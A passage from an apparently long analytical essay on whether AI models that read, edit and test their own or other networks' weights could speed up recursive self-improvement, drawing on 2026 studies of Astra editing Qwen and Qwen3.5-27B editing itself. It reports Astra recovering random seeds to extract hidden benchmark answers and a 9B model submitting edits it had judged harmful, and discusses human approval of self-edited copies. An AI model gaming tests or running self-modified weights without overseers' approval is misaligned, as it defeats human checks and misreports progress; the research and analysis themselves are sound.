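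| Post-training | Shorter than pre-training, but growing | None | Vanishes |
| Evaluation | Four weeks for outside tests of GPT-5, days for some later models | Minutes for a narrow test, as long as before for a broad one | Remains |
| Approval and release | People decide, then servers load the new file | Depends on who may run the edited copy | Depends on permission |

An ordinary round gives a new model that may be better at almost everything, while the best edit in these sessions raised accuracy on unseen maths problems by 6.6 percentage points. But about 1,750 sessions of two and a half hours fit into half a year, so each session would need to contribute only 1/1,750 as much as an ordinary round to match it, provided that the gains add up. Fan and colleagues did not try to accumulate gains. Every session started from the original weights, and each edit the model submitted replaced the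 previous one.

### What read access contributes

Reading the weights can expose some faults before anyone runs the network. In another of these experiments, the researchers overwrote part of a copy of the model with random noise and asked the model to find the damage. For each of many matrices, the model divided the largest weight by a typical weight in the same matrix. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others.

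Hidden states need run access as well, because they exist only while the network is computing. They can show where a problem arises inside the network. When one of the model's answers got stuck repeating the same few sentences, the repetition was visible in the text, but the hidden states also showed the network returning to almost exactly the same state every 32 tokens. The difference between these states and those of an answer that finished gave the model something specific to edit. Better-targeted edits mean fewer wasted trials, which shortens the experiments.

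A system can also get this benefit when someone else inspects it. Engineers at an AI company can already inspect its models' activations, and so can an AI agent they assign to study a different model. Whoever does the inspecting also has to understand what they see. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, statistics and sample values from any matrix it picked. When they listed the matrices in layer order, 62% of the model's valid edits went to the first layer on the list. When they shuffled the list, that layer got 2.9%. The model seems to have picked whatever came first, and more access to its weights would save no time if it used them this way.

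### What write access contributes

Write access lets a system skip the training run, apparently the largest saving in the table, though developers partly choose how long that run takes. Forethought's analysis concludes that months-long training runs would probably delay an intelligence explosion driven by software alone rather than prevent it. If progress were very fast, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would favour shorter runs. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could make the run three times shorter, about three weeks, and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. Forethought also lists ways to improve a system without a long run, including better scaffolds, brief fine-tuning and changes to parts of an existing network. Direct editing is one way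 to make such changes, and it should be compared with the other methods and with the shortest useful training run, which may take far less than three months.

Editing also can't replace everything that training does. The successful edits so far are tiny. The best models in *Self-WSP* each differed from their starting point in at most 0.2% of their weights, and one differed in only 16 weights. Changes this small can adjust abilities the model already gained in training, but they probably couldn't add a large body of new facts or produce weights for an entirely new design. A system that needed either would still have to wait for a training run, even with full access to its own weights.

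A change to the weights also persists. An instruction in a prompt lasts only as long as it stays in the prompt, and extra reasoning time uses more computation on every answer. An edited model needs neither, so its developer has to make the improvement only once. Every server that loads the new weights then has it, whereas a researcher who learns a trick has to teach it to colleagues one by one. Ordinary releases have this advantage too, but an edit, including a harmful one, can be much easier to send around. The most successful edit in Fan and colleagues' sessions added 0.5 to a single group of parameters in each of 48 layers, which can be written in one line of code.

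### What run access contributes

A system that could write to its weights but not run the result couldn't test whether its edits helped. Run access lets it test them, and edits to a copy are easy to reverse. Both studies made experimental edits to a copy and left the original unchanged until test results supported the change. In Fan and colleagues' later sessions, the model could test up to four edits side by side against the unedited network. A failed edit uses up one test, whereas a failed training run may use up weeks of work by thousands of chips, even though developers save copies during training.

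Permission to use a changed copy is separate from permission to test it, and the two studies handled use differently. Fan and colleagues kept the editing model on its original weights throughout each session, which protected it from its own mistakes. A smaller model in the same family, with 9 billion weights, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, and a system already running on those weights could hardly have repaired them. Ling and colleagues instead applied each accepted edit to the model that would propose the next one, which allows one improvement to contribute to the next within hours. But the results were about the same on average when the editor kept its original weights and only the problem-solver changed. The rounds were short, but the changed model was no better at editing, so the recursive gain in that experiment was close to zero.

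Reversibility is also limited because deleting a faulty copy doesn't undo the emails it sent or the code it added to other systems while it was in use. Neither study could show this, since their models only answered test questions.

Freedom from human approval comes from permission to run the changed copy without asking, though it is often counted as a benefit of weight access. A company could let a system read, edit and test its own weights and still require a person to approve the result before it is used. It could also let an automatic pipeline train and deploy successors without approval, without giving any model access to its own weights. Fan and colleagues want a person to confirm every new version a model makes of itself, after tests of safety as well as performance. If that takes a week, the cycle delay is at least a week, even if the edit took an afternoon.

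### Testing whether a change helped

According to *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), a mechanism for improvement has to propose changes, evaluate them, select some and apply them. Write access mainly speeds up the applying. Evaluation takes up much of the remaining time, and it was already the bottleneck in the experiments with Qwen3.5-27B. In one session that allowed 16,384 tokens per answer, each batch of test answers took about half an hour. In another, the model ran out of time after 7 of its 20 permitted runs and had chosen its edit from a single pair of answers. When the researchers cut the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model used all 20 runs and based its final edit on 40 answers.

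The quicker tests were also less accurate. The edit from that session raised the score by 7.3 points in the model's own short tests, but by only 1.1 points on new problems at full length.

Small tests let bad changes through as well. In one version of *Self-WSP*, the program accepted an edit if it gained at least one correct answer over two batches of 32 questions, without losing any on either batch. More than 40% of the rounds that accepted an edit under this rule lowered the model's accuracy on separate questions. With batches of 128 and a stricter rule, a third of such rounds still lowered accuracy on the harder of the two sets of maths problems.

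Measuring an edit's effect more reliably requires more test problems. In their later sessions, Fan and colleagues tested each finished edit on 256 reserved problems, with two answers per problem, and the standard error of the measured change was usually about 1.2 points. That test could not reliably detect a real gain of one point. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, so reducing it to half a point would take nearly 1,500 problems. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many problems, so testing requires more computation as the large, easy improvements run out.

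More chips can shorten testing by running thousands of questions at once, so the time depends on the longest single test. A maths problem may take a few minutes. But the loop requires the system to get better at AI research, and the most direct test of that is to have it do some research and see whether the results hold up, which can take days or weeks. A broad check for side effects is slow too. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used more than 20 billion tokens of the model GPT-6 Astra while trying it on practical tasks before its launch. Yang told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification", and access to weights does little to close it.

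### What a shorter delay is worth

How much a shorter delay matters can be worked out from the equation for the growth rate λ of a small lead:

λ + vσ = vσR·exp(−λτ)

Suppose that the reproduction number R is 1.2, just above the threshold. The product vσ is the rate at which a lead would shrink without feedback. As a rough guide to its size, Forethought estimates that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, which would make v about 1.4 if efficiency is a fair stand-in for the cost of research tasks. If the hardening rate σ is also about 1.4, an assumption that nobody has measured, vσ comes to 2 a year. Research ten times as fast would bring it to 20. Solving the equation numerically gives these growth rates and doubling times:

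| Cycle delay τ | λ at vσ = 2 | Lead doubles in | λ at vσ = 20 | Lead doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.19 | 3.7 years | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| One month | 0.33 | 2.1 years | 1.38 | 6 months |
| One day | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 3.75 | 67 days |
| None | 0.40 | 1.7 years | 4.00 | 63 days |

At the slower pace of research, cutting the delay from six months to a day roughly doubles the growth rate. At the faster pace, the same cut multiplies it by 11. Burtsev's approximation for values of R close to 1 explains the difference:

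λ ≈ vσ(R − 1)/(1 + vσRτ)

The numerator is the growth rate with no delay, and the denominator is roughly the factor by which waiting reduces it. With a six-month delay, that factor is 2.2 in the slow case and 13 in the fast one. Without feedback, a lead lasts six months on average when vσ is 2, so adding a six-month wait only doubles the time between improvements. When vσ is 20, a lead lasts about 18 days, so nearly all of the time between improvements is spent waiting.

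The first row of the table also shows why the delay matters to a laboratory with very fast research. Making research ten times as fast less than doubles the growth rate λ if each improvement still takes six months to feed back into research, because the ceiling on λ, ln(R)/τ, is then only about 0.36. A company whose AI systems did most of its research would be in this position, with plenty of ideas held up by its training runs and release process. Weight access would be worth far more to it than to a company still limited by the speed of its researchers.

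The row for a one-month delay is probably more realistic than the one for a one-day delay. If a system skips training but still needs about a month of evaluation and approval, a lead in the fast case doubles every six months rather than every 67 days. Most of the possible speedup would then have to come from shortening the testing.

Below the threshold, a shorter delay instead makes the lead fade faster. At R = 0.8 and vσ = 2, λ is −0.22 with a delay of six months and −0.40 with a delay of a day. At vσ = 20, the figures are −0.41 and −3.83. As in a pile below the threshold, an improvement and everything that follows from it add up to a fixed total whatever the delay, here five times the original improvement. A laboratory would still be glad to have those gains in months instead of years, and the burst might look from outside like the start of an explosion.

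A system with access to its weights plausibly "could iterate faster", but that doesn't mean its improvements would compound. For that, access would have to raise R, and speeding up carelessly could lower it. Suppose a laboratory with R = 1.2 cuts its delay to a day by dropping most of its tests, and bad edits then reduce the surviving share χ by a fifth. R falls to 0.96, so the loop dies out even though each round is much faster.

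## Models that edit the weights of other networks

Access to weights can do little for R unless a system can find edits that make a network better. The simplest test is to have a strong model edit a different, weaker one, because a bad edit then can't damage the editor. Weight-space programming got its name from the experiments in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), which four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published on 2 November 2026. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, a series of networks to read, repair or write, and did not let it train any of them.

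### Stopping a small model from looping

The best-known experiment used Qwen3.5-0.8B, an openly published model with about 800 million weights. It reasons in writing before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit, and it solved only 7.9% of the problems. The MIT group asked Astra to make the model better at maths. Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python, but it could make only 50 requests to run the network, each covering a batch of problems or texts.

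The group released complete logs, which *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) uses to explain the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts. In each pair, one text contained productive reasoning and the other contained the same reasoning stuck in a loop. Astra ran all eight texts through the network and recorded the hidden states at one layer, each a list of 1,024 numbers. It then subtracted the average hidden state for the productive texts from the average for the looping texts and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result, u, is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the model loops.

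Astra then looked for weights that push the hidden state in that direction. Part of each layer's output comes from a matrix with 3,584 columns of 1,024 numbers each. For every token, the layer multiplies each column by an activation and adds the sum to the hidden state. A column that points partly along u therefore pushes the model towards looping whenever its activation is positive. Astra edited such columns in layers 15 and 19.

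### Removing a direction from a matrix

The operation is easier to follow in two dimensions than in 1,024. Suppose that u is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, and that the matrix has two columns, (2, 1) and (−1, 2). To find how far a column points along u, multiply the matching entries and add the results. The first column gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and the second gives −1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 1. Then subtract that amount of u from each column:

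(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

(−1, 2) − 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.6, 1.2)

Both new columns are at right angles to u, so the new matrix's output has no component along u, whatever the activations are. For example, if the activations are 3 and 1, the old matrix outputs 3 × (2, 1) + (−1, 2) = (5, 5), which has a component of 7 along u. The new matrix outputs (0.8, −0.6), which is (5, 5) minus 7u. The rest of the output is unchanged.

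The general formula turns each column w into

w − α(u·w)u

where u·w is the amount calculated above and α (alpha) sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1 the edit removes the direction, and above 1 it reverses it. At α = 6, the first column becomes (−5.2, −8.6), which contains −10 units of u instead of 2.

Astra tried several strengths on practice problems, where the original model scored about 9%. Editing every column in both layers raised the score to 33% at α = 1 and 48% at α = 3, while a random direction gave only 12.5%. The edit that Astra finally submitted scored 55%. It used α = 6 on just the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most u on looping text. This reversed the direction in those columns, although people usually describe the edit as removing it. The reversed columns presumably cancel some of the u that the unedited columns still write.

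The edit covered 64 columns of 1,024 weights in each of two layers, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The edited model scored 48.1% on MATH-500, and the share of answers that hit the token limit fell from 93% to 33%. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, though Astra had worked only on maths.

### How much the edit added

The edit let the model finish its answers but didn't teach it any maths. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested Astra on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. With the same tools, Astra raised that model's score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. According to Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, Astra's prompt also hinted at Qwen's problem by mentioning looping as a possible issue, though not how to fix it.

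This limits how much such edits could contribute to self-amplifying improvement. Once the model has stopped looping, another gain of that size would require another fault of similar size to fix, and a well-trained model may not have many. The hardening rate, in Burtsev's terms, would therefore be steep.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, rated the evidence for this experiment among the strongest of the MIT experiments. The group had measured the effect over many problems, and an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face had rebuilt the edited model from the logs and tested it again. But Astra had made only one attempt at each request budget, so nobody could tell how much results would vary between attempts. The results also didn't rise steadily with the budget. With 25 requests, the edited model reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, and its IFEval score was 39.9%, compared with 49.0% with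 10 requests. Maier also pointed out that the group hadn't compared the edit with simpler ways to stop the loops.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) soon ran both tests in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*. They had Astra edit the same model for maths three separate times, with 50 requests each. The edits raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. All three changed layer 23, which the MIT edit had not changed, and the best changed only 1,023 weights. Several different edits can therefore fix the loops, though one of the three searches found only a small improvement. An edit made for maths also raised the model's score on SciBench, a set of science problems, from 1.4% to 21.5%, while the edit Astra made specifically for SciBench reached only 18.5%. This makes sense if looping was the main obstacle in both subjects.

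In six of the 16 searches that Hu and colleagues ran, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that its edits helped. Four of those six were on Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model that already solved 97.7% of MATH-500. Astra kept its edits to that model for three other benchmarks, where they added 1.5 to 3 points.

Astra's edit looks less impressive next to methods that need less computation. Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard method for finding the best values under a set of constraints. Astra had spent about eight hours choosing columns and strengths, while the linear program chose them in a couple of runs of about a minute each. The resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's in the same tests. When Barry found the loop direction with a simple repetition detector instead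 of Astra's texts, the score was still 47.8%.

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, compared the edit with ordinary gradient training. Training the small model for two to nine minutes on one chip, using correct answers it had written itself, fixed many of the loops. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the trained model about 46%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the trained model 39.5%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's change worked best, scoring 62.2% at the longer limit.

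Astra had therefore found something that this training missed, but its attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 spent waiting for a service to come back online (Franzen, 2026, *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*). A short training run took minutes. The comparison is a little unfair to Astra, since Barry and Syed already knew that looping was the fault to fix, and Barry reused Astra's choice of layers, but reasoning about the weights still didn't shorten the round here.

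### Whether a person could have done it

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* describes Astra's ability as "well past what we'd expect from humans or conventional algorithms". Goedecke (2026) disagrees in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, arguing that a competent researcher with a looping model would also write some texts that loop and some that don't, find the difference between their hidden states, and trim the weights that contribute most to it. Goedecke compares editing weights with patching a compiled program. Patching can work, but programmers normally change the source code and recompile it, and the equivalent for a neural network is training. On this view, AI will speed up AI research by improving training.

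Wang and colleagues support the first part of this argument by showing that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an established technique that shifts a network's hidden states along a fixed direction. But they found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers would have, so Astra applied the known method well.

Goedecke's argument counts against the claim of superhuman skill, but it matters less for premise 5. A system can shorten a round of improvement without outdoing a good researcher, as long as it does the researcher's work whenever that work comes up, in as many copies as it can run. The speed of ordinary training is a stronger objection.

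Some evidence suggests that edits can also do more than remove faults. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) looked at tasks that a weak model can do when its prompt includes examples. They asked four leading models to edit the weak model so that it could do the task without the examples. In most runs, the editing model measured how the examples shifted the hidden state and wrote that shift into the weights. Across six tasks, the edited models were about as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, though they did worse when the wording changed. When the editors could use only the examples provided, only the strongest editor matched fine-tuning. The edits made permanent an ability that the weak models had already gained in training but had shown only temporarily, when prompted with examples.

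### Repairing and writing small networks

Takehi and colleagues also tested whether Astra could work on smaller networks without tools, by reading and writing their weights as text. One of these networks, with 172,000 weights, controlled a simulated car that had to back up before jumping over a strip. The network failed in all 256 test runs. Astra read its weights and a recording of one failure, then changed 3.5% of the weights in a single attempt. The repaired network succeeded in all 1,024 tests. Maier accepts the measurement but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

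Astra also wrote networks from scratch for three simple video games, in one reply each and without testing them. The MIT group compared these with networks it had trained for 500 million steps by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In Breakout, Astra's network scored 517 and the trained one scored 25. Astra's networks scored lower than the trained ones in the other two games, with 53 against 55 in Asterix and 53 against 89 in Seaquest.

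Astra's win in Breakout depended as much on the trained network's score as on the score of the network Astra wrote. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) mentions another group that reached 679 with well-tuned PPO, though perhaps under different rules. Goworek and Hickey's team, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, repeated the weight-writing experiment three times, and Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on versions of the game that the team had invented, with the board mirrored or upside down, so it wasn't reproducing a network from its training data.

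These networks are programs written as weights. The network from the MIT experiment uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, and the rest are zero. A few of its units calculate where the ball will land, and others move the paddle there. Goworek and colleagues asked two AI models to translate the network back into Python, and both translations gave the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Every model they tested scored higher when it wrote its strategy as ordinary code than as weights.

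Astra did much worse when it had no obvious program to write. Goworek and colleagues asked it for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again without data or tools. Its three attempts averaged 50% accuracy, whereas comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and training the same kind of network gives 97%. Language models are much more like the digit network than the Breakout one, since nobody knows a short list of rules for writing good English or proving theorems. For now, this method could not produce the weights of a new language model.

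Networks written by language models may also be hard to improve by training. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) tested such networks on unpublished games. The networks played well on new levels, but a single ordinary PPO update destroyed most of one network's success. If that is typical, developers could not easily refine a written network by training, and the gains from writing and training would not add up as they did when Syed edited a trained model.

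Goworek and colleagues suspect that running a leading model long enough to write or edit a small network may cost more than training the network from scratch. They think this would probably undermine hopes of using weight editing for recursive self-improvement.

### Reading a network without running it

A model that could tell what a network does from its weights alone would avoid many of the tests that slow down each round. In the MIT experiments, Astra read the weights of four game-playing networks as plain numbers and named the right game every time, and it also named the shapes that three image-generating networks drew. Maier considers this weak evidence because there were only seven answers and the set-up gave Astra many clues. Each weight in the first layer of a game network belongs to a particular square of the board, and the prompt listed which inputs represented the player, the obstacles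 and the rewards. Goedecke used three lines of Python to turn those weights into a heat map in which Breakout's paddle appears as a row along the bottom.

Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT group had not used. Astra identified where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In a game where the player hits moles as they come out of holes, it found all nine holes and named the game, but incorrectly described the player as catching the moles by stepping on them. The team also tested it on dangerous behaviour. They trained small language models to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, and asked Astra to pick out the faulty model from the weights alone. It succeeded in all 10 attempts when the fault had been present throughout training, but in only 7 of 10 when later training had added it, which is hardly better than guessing. It never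 found the keyword or described what the faulty model did.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) looked more closely at how a model reads weights by giving Claude Opus 5.5 all the weights of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each, and no tools. Opus was good at local calculations. For example, it worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. It also found that the last layer of another network split its ten outputs into two groups, which matched the vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10, a widely used image dataset.

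Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. Opus found the two groups in their new positions but still named the classes in the standard CIFAR-10 order, and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It also examined a network that classified satellite photographs with 99.6% accuracy, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog". A reader who followed the calculation from image to output would not depend on the order of the labels. Ahmed concludes that Opus combined arithmetic near the network's input and output with what it remembered of well-known datasets, rather than tracing the calculation in between.

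Most of these tests were single runs on one model, and none involved editing. Following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may also be impossible for any reader. Developers would have little reason to restrict a model to reading weights by hand, and Astra was not restricted in this way when it edited Qwen. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra read raw numbers only for networks of up to 172,000 weights. Astra had Python in every MIT experiment on a language model, and in the one on Qwen it could also run the network. Success at naming small networks is therefore weak evidence of how well a model could diagnose a large one, where it would depend on using code and running the network.

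### What editing agents could not do

Two benchmarks tested these abilities over a wider range of tasks. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) has 42 tasks in five tracks, on networks of 2,000 to 7 billion weights. Agents may analyse a network's weights with code, but they may not train it, and they may run it only as often as the task allows. Each task has a maximum score of 1, and agents lose points if an edit damages the network's other abilities.

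| Track in WeightBench | What the agent has to do | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Find out what a network does without running it | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repair | Fix a fault without harming other abilities | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Feasibility | Tell an impossible edit from a difficult one | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing | Write a working network from scratch | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compression | Make a network smaller without using data | 0.21 | 0.22 |

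GPT-6.1-sol did not attempt the four repair tasks that involve looping, so its repair score is not directly comparable. Agents did well at reading small networks and writing game-playing ones, but none came close to a gradient-trained fix when repairing a language model. The low scores are partly due to the rules. For half of the tasks, the example solution uses something the agents don't have, such as gradient training, so it is not evidence that the agents could have solved the task. Runs that the benchmark's automatic checks flag as possible cheating also score zero until a person reviews them, so all the scores are lower bounds.

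The feasibility result matters most for repeated improvement. All the Claude models scored about 0.5 on this track, roughly what guessing would give. They could not distinguish a network with a skill that a fault was blocking, as in Qwen, from one that had never learned the skill. An editor with this weakness would spend many of its rounds on edits that cannot work.

The second benchmark, WEBench, contains 210 tasks on small networks, so an agent can't fail just because a network is too big. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave Astra access to Python and let it run the network up to 50 times per problem. Astra solved 83% of 1,461 problems, including all 448 in which the weights alone determined the answer.

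Some of Astra's solutions were impressive. In one task, it had to adapt an image classifier to photographs with some colour values missing, without seeing any photographs. Astra used training statistics stored in one layer of the network to work out how neighbouring colour values are related, then changed the weights so that the network would fill in the missing values. This worked in 49 of 50 cases.

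Of Astra's 243 failures, 228 were on problems where the answer depended on how a trained network would behave on real data that Astra couldn't see. In one task, it had to rewrite the last layer of a classifier so that each pair of similar pet breeds became a single class. Astra averaged the weights for the two breeds and failed on all ten networks. A photograph shows only one of the breeds, so the averaged weights give it a lower score than that breed's own weights would, and another class can score higher. Taking the larger of each pair of weights works on eight of the ten networks. Astra submitted its answers without testing them, and in 163 of the 243 failures it never ran the network, although it had the access to do so.

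Astra also found shortcuts in some of the early tasks. The files contained traces of the random numbers used to create the networks, and in 15 of 25 attempts Astra recovered the seed, the number from which a computer generates all the others. It could then reconstruct the networks' starting weights and find hidden answers. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded those results and rebuilt the tasks. A laboratory that accepted edits automatically would need to protect its tests in the same way, or it might adopt changes that raise a score without improving the model.

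Astra solved one of 15 problems with unseen photographs, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved 14. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani had picked problems on which Astra did worst, which exaggerates the gap, but the later model's results show that 14 of them could be solved under the same rules.

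## Models that change their own weights

Astra edits other networks but doesn't change itself, so its edits don't make it better at editing. Recursive self-improvement requires changes to the system that makes the improvements. In November 2026, two groups published experiments in which language models edited their own weights directly. In earlier work, a model wrote its own training material and was then trained on it with ordinary gradient descent.

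### Writing its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presented SEAL, the best-known system of this kind. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains instructions for how a training program should change the model. The self-edit usually consists of training examples and sometimes includes settings such as the number of passes through them.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, had to learn facts from short passages, then answer questions without seeing the passages again. SEAL uses two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on this material, and the copy answers the questions. The outer loop teaches the model to write more useful lists. In each round, the model wrote five lists for each of 50 passages,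 and the researchers trained and tested a copy for each list. They then trained the model to write lists more like those that had worked best.

The original model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning it on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%. Adding the model's own lists raised it to 39.7%, and using lists by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, instead raised it to 46.3%. After two rounds of the outer loop, the small model's own lists led to a slightly higher score of 47.0%.

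For visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, an even smaller model chose its training settings and ways to create more training examples. The share of its self-edits that led to a correct answer rose from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, though, and the researchers had picked ones that could be solved every time with settings chosen by a person.

SEAL therefore made a model better at improving itself, within a narrow task. The rise from 39.7% to 47.0% came entirely from better self-edits, which the model learned to write through a training procedure designed by people. The facts the model learned did not cause the rise, because the researchers discarded the copies that had learned them. The gains shrank after the second round. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so running the 250 tests in a round one after another would take two to three hours.

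When Zweiger and colleagues instead kept the updates and trained the model on one passage after another, it gradually got worse at answering questions about the earlier passages. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens when new training overwrites what older training stored in the same weights. In a long loop, it would lower χ, the share of each gain that survives.

*STABLE* (2025) addresses forgetting with a gate that limits how much old knowledge the model can lose in each self-edit. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) lets the model, Qwen3-8B, write its own instructions, whereas in SEAL people wrote the instruction that asks for a list of implications. When Qwen3-8B could consult an archive of earlier attempts, its instructions worked almost as well as the best one written by people.

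In all of these systems, an optimiser changes the weights and the model never inspects them. *Towards Self-Editing Models*, a blog post by one of SEAL's creators, describes a more distant goal, a model that continually edits itself without relying only on an external optimiser, like a script that rewrites its own source file each time it runs.

### Eight sessions of direct editing

Fan and colleagues told Qwen3.5-27B that the weights in front of it were its own and asked it to become better at competition maths by changing them. In each session, it could run code up to 200 times and run the network up to 20 times. The software blocked gradients, optimisers and the internet. It also blocked some edits that were too easy, such as multiplying a whole matrix by one number, which works much like changing how randomly the model picks its words. The instructions prohibited edits that would make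 the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

The main results come from eight three-hour sessions that differed only in the random seed used to generate the model's replies. Once the model had settled on an edit, the software tested it on 256 reserved problems, and the model then chose whether to submit it. The researchers evaluated each submitted edit on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem. They compared these answers with the original model's answers to the same problems from the same seeds, using a statistical test fixed in advance.

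| Session | The model's edit | Change in the reserved test (points) | Decision | Change on unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Made the memory of 7 layers fade faster | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5, within chance |
| 2 | Reversed one direction in the last layer | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None passed the model's own tests | – | Withdrew | – |
| 5 and 6 | Changed how fast the memory of 1 or 9 layers fades | +0.2 in each | Withdrew | – |
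| 8 | Made the memory of 48 layers fade slightly faster | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

The layers with a fading memory keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. According to the model's description, the edit in session 8 makes old material fade sooner, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often.

The five withdrawals suggest that the model has good judgement. In sessions 5 and 6 the measured gain was much smaller than its standard error of 1.2 points, so the model was right not to rely on it. The withdrawals also show how uncertain the outcome of a single session is. If each withdrawal counts as a gain of zero, the average gain per session was 1.4 points, about a fifth of the headline figure.

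Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use never fell over the eight sessions, rising from 57.2% to 57.8%, 61.3% and finally 63.8%. The order means little because every session started from the original weights, so these were eight separate attempts at the same task. Three unrelated edits would appear in ascending order by chance one time in six. No rule selected the better edit, either. A developer who had kept the edit with the best score in the reserved test would have chosen session 2's and ended at 61.3%.

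### Answers that finish

On the unseen problems, the original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of its answers, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. The published figures are enough to check how much of the gain comes from finishing more often:

| Weights | Answers finished | Answers correct | Correct as a share of finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86% |
| After session 2 | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86% |
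| After session 8 | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86% |

The last column doesn't change, so nearly all of the gain comes from the extra finished answers. The newly finished answers are probably to harder problems, though, and getting 86% of those right might take slightly better reasoning than before. The figures aren't enough to confirm this, but they show no sign of a large improvement in reasoning.

The original model got stuck in repetitive loops in only 5.6% of its answers. On one such problem, it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit the token limit, while the edited model answered correctly. Most of the original model's unfinished answers were just long, and a higher limit might have fixed many of them without the edit. The edit still has a practical advantage, because a higher limit uses more computation on every long answer.

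The same figures give a rough ceiling on the gains from finishing more answers. If every answer finished and 86% were right, the model would score 86%, about 22 points above session 8's result.

### Why the smaller models failed

Fan and colleagues gave the same task to three smaller models from the same family, with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights. They also gave each model a copy of itself that they had deliberately damaged.

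| Model | Code runs that failed | Tests of its own edits | Result on its own weights | Accuracy of the damaged copy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 90% | 0 | No edit | No repair |
| 4B | 12% | 17 | Withdrew its edits | 0% |
| 9B | 37% | 18 | 47.5% to 0% | 0% |
| 27B | 12% | 15 | 57.2% to 58.3% | 33% |

The row for the 27B model shows a session from before the eight above, with no reserved test.

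The 2B model had changed nothing after 160 turns, and in its reasoning it described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights". The 4B model could write working code and tested its edits. In every test it solved 40% to 50% of the problems with its original weights and none with the edited weights, but it kept adding edits until it had altered 240 matrices and lists of weights. It withdrew the edits only at the end.

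The 9B model tested its edits only on problems that it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss in accuracy. It concluded that its changes had made things worse or had no effect, but submitted them anyway. On every unseen problem, the edited model wrote garbled text until it ran out of tokens. In one session, the 27B model similarly tried an edit on ten looping problems it had picked itself, but it then tested thirty others, saw almost no difference and withdrew the edit.

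So the models differed more in how well they ran experiments than in how well they chose weights. Fan and colleagues agree, and add that self-editing "emerges with scale". The evidence for a trend is thin, because each of the smaller models had only one full session on its own weights and one on its damaged copy. If the pattern holds, larger models should be better self-editors, but that would not show whether a model becomes a better self-editor by editing itself.

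### Repairing a damaged copy

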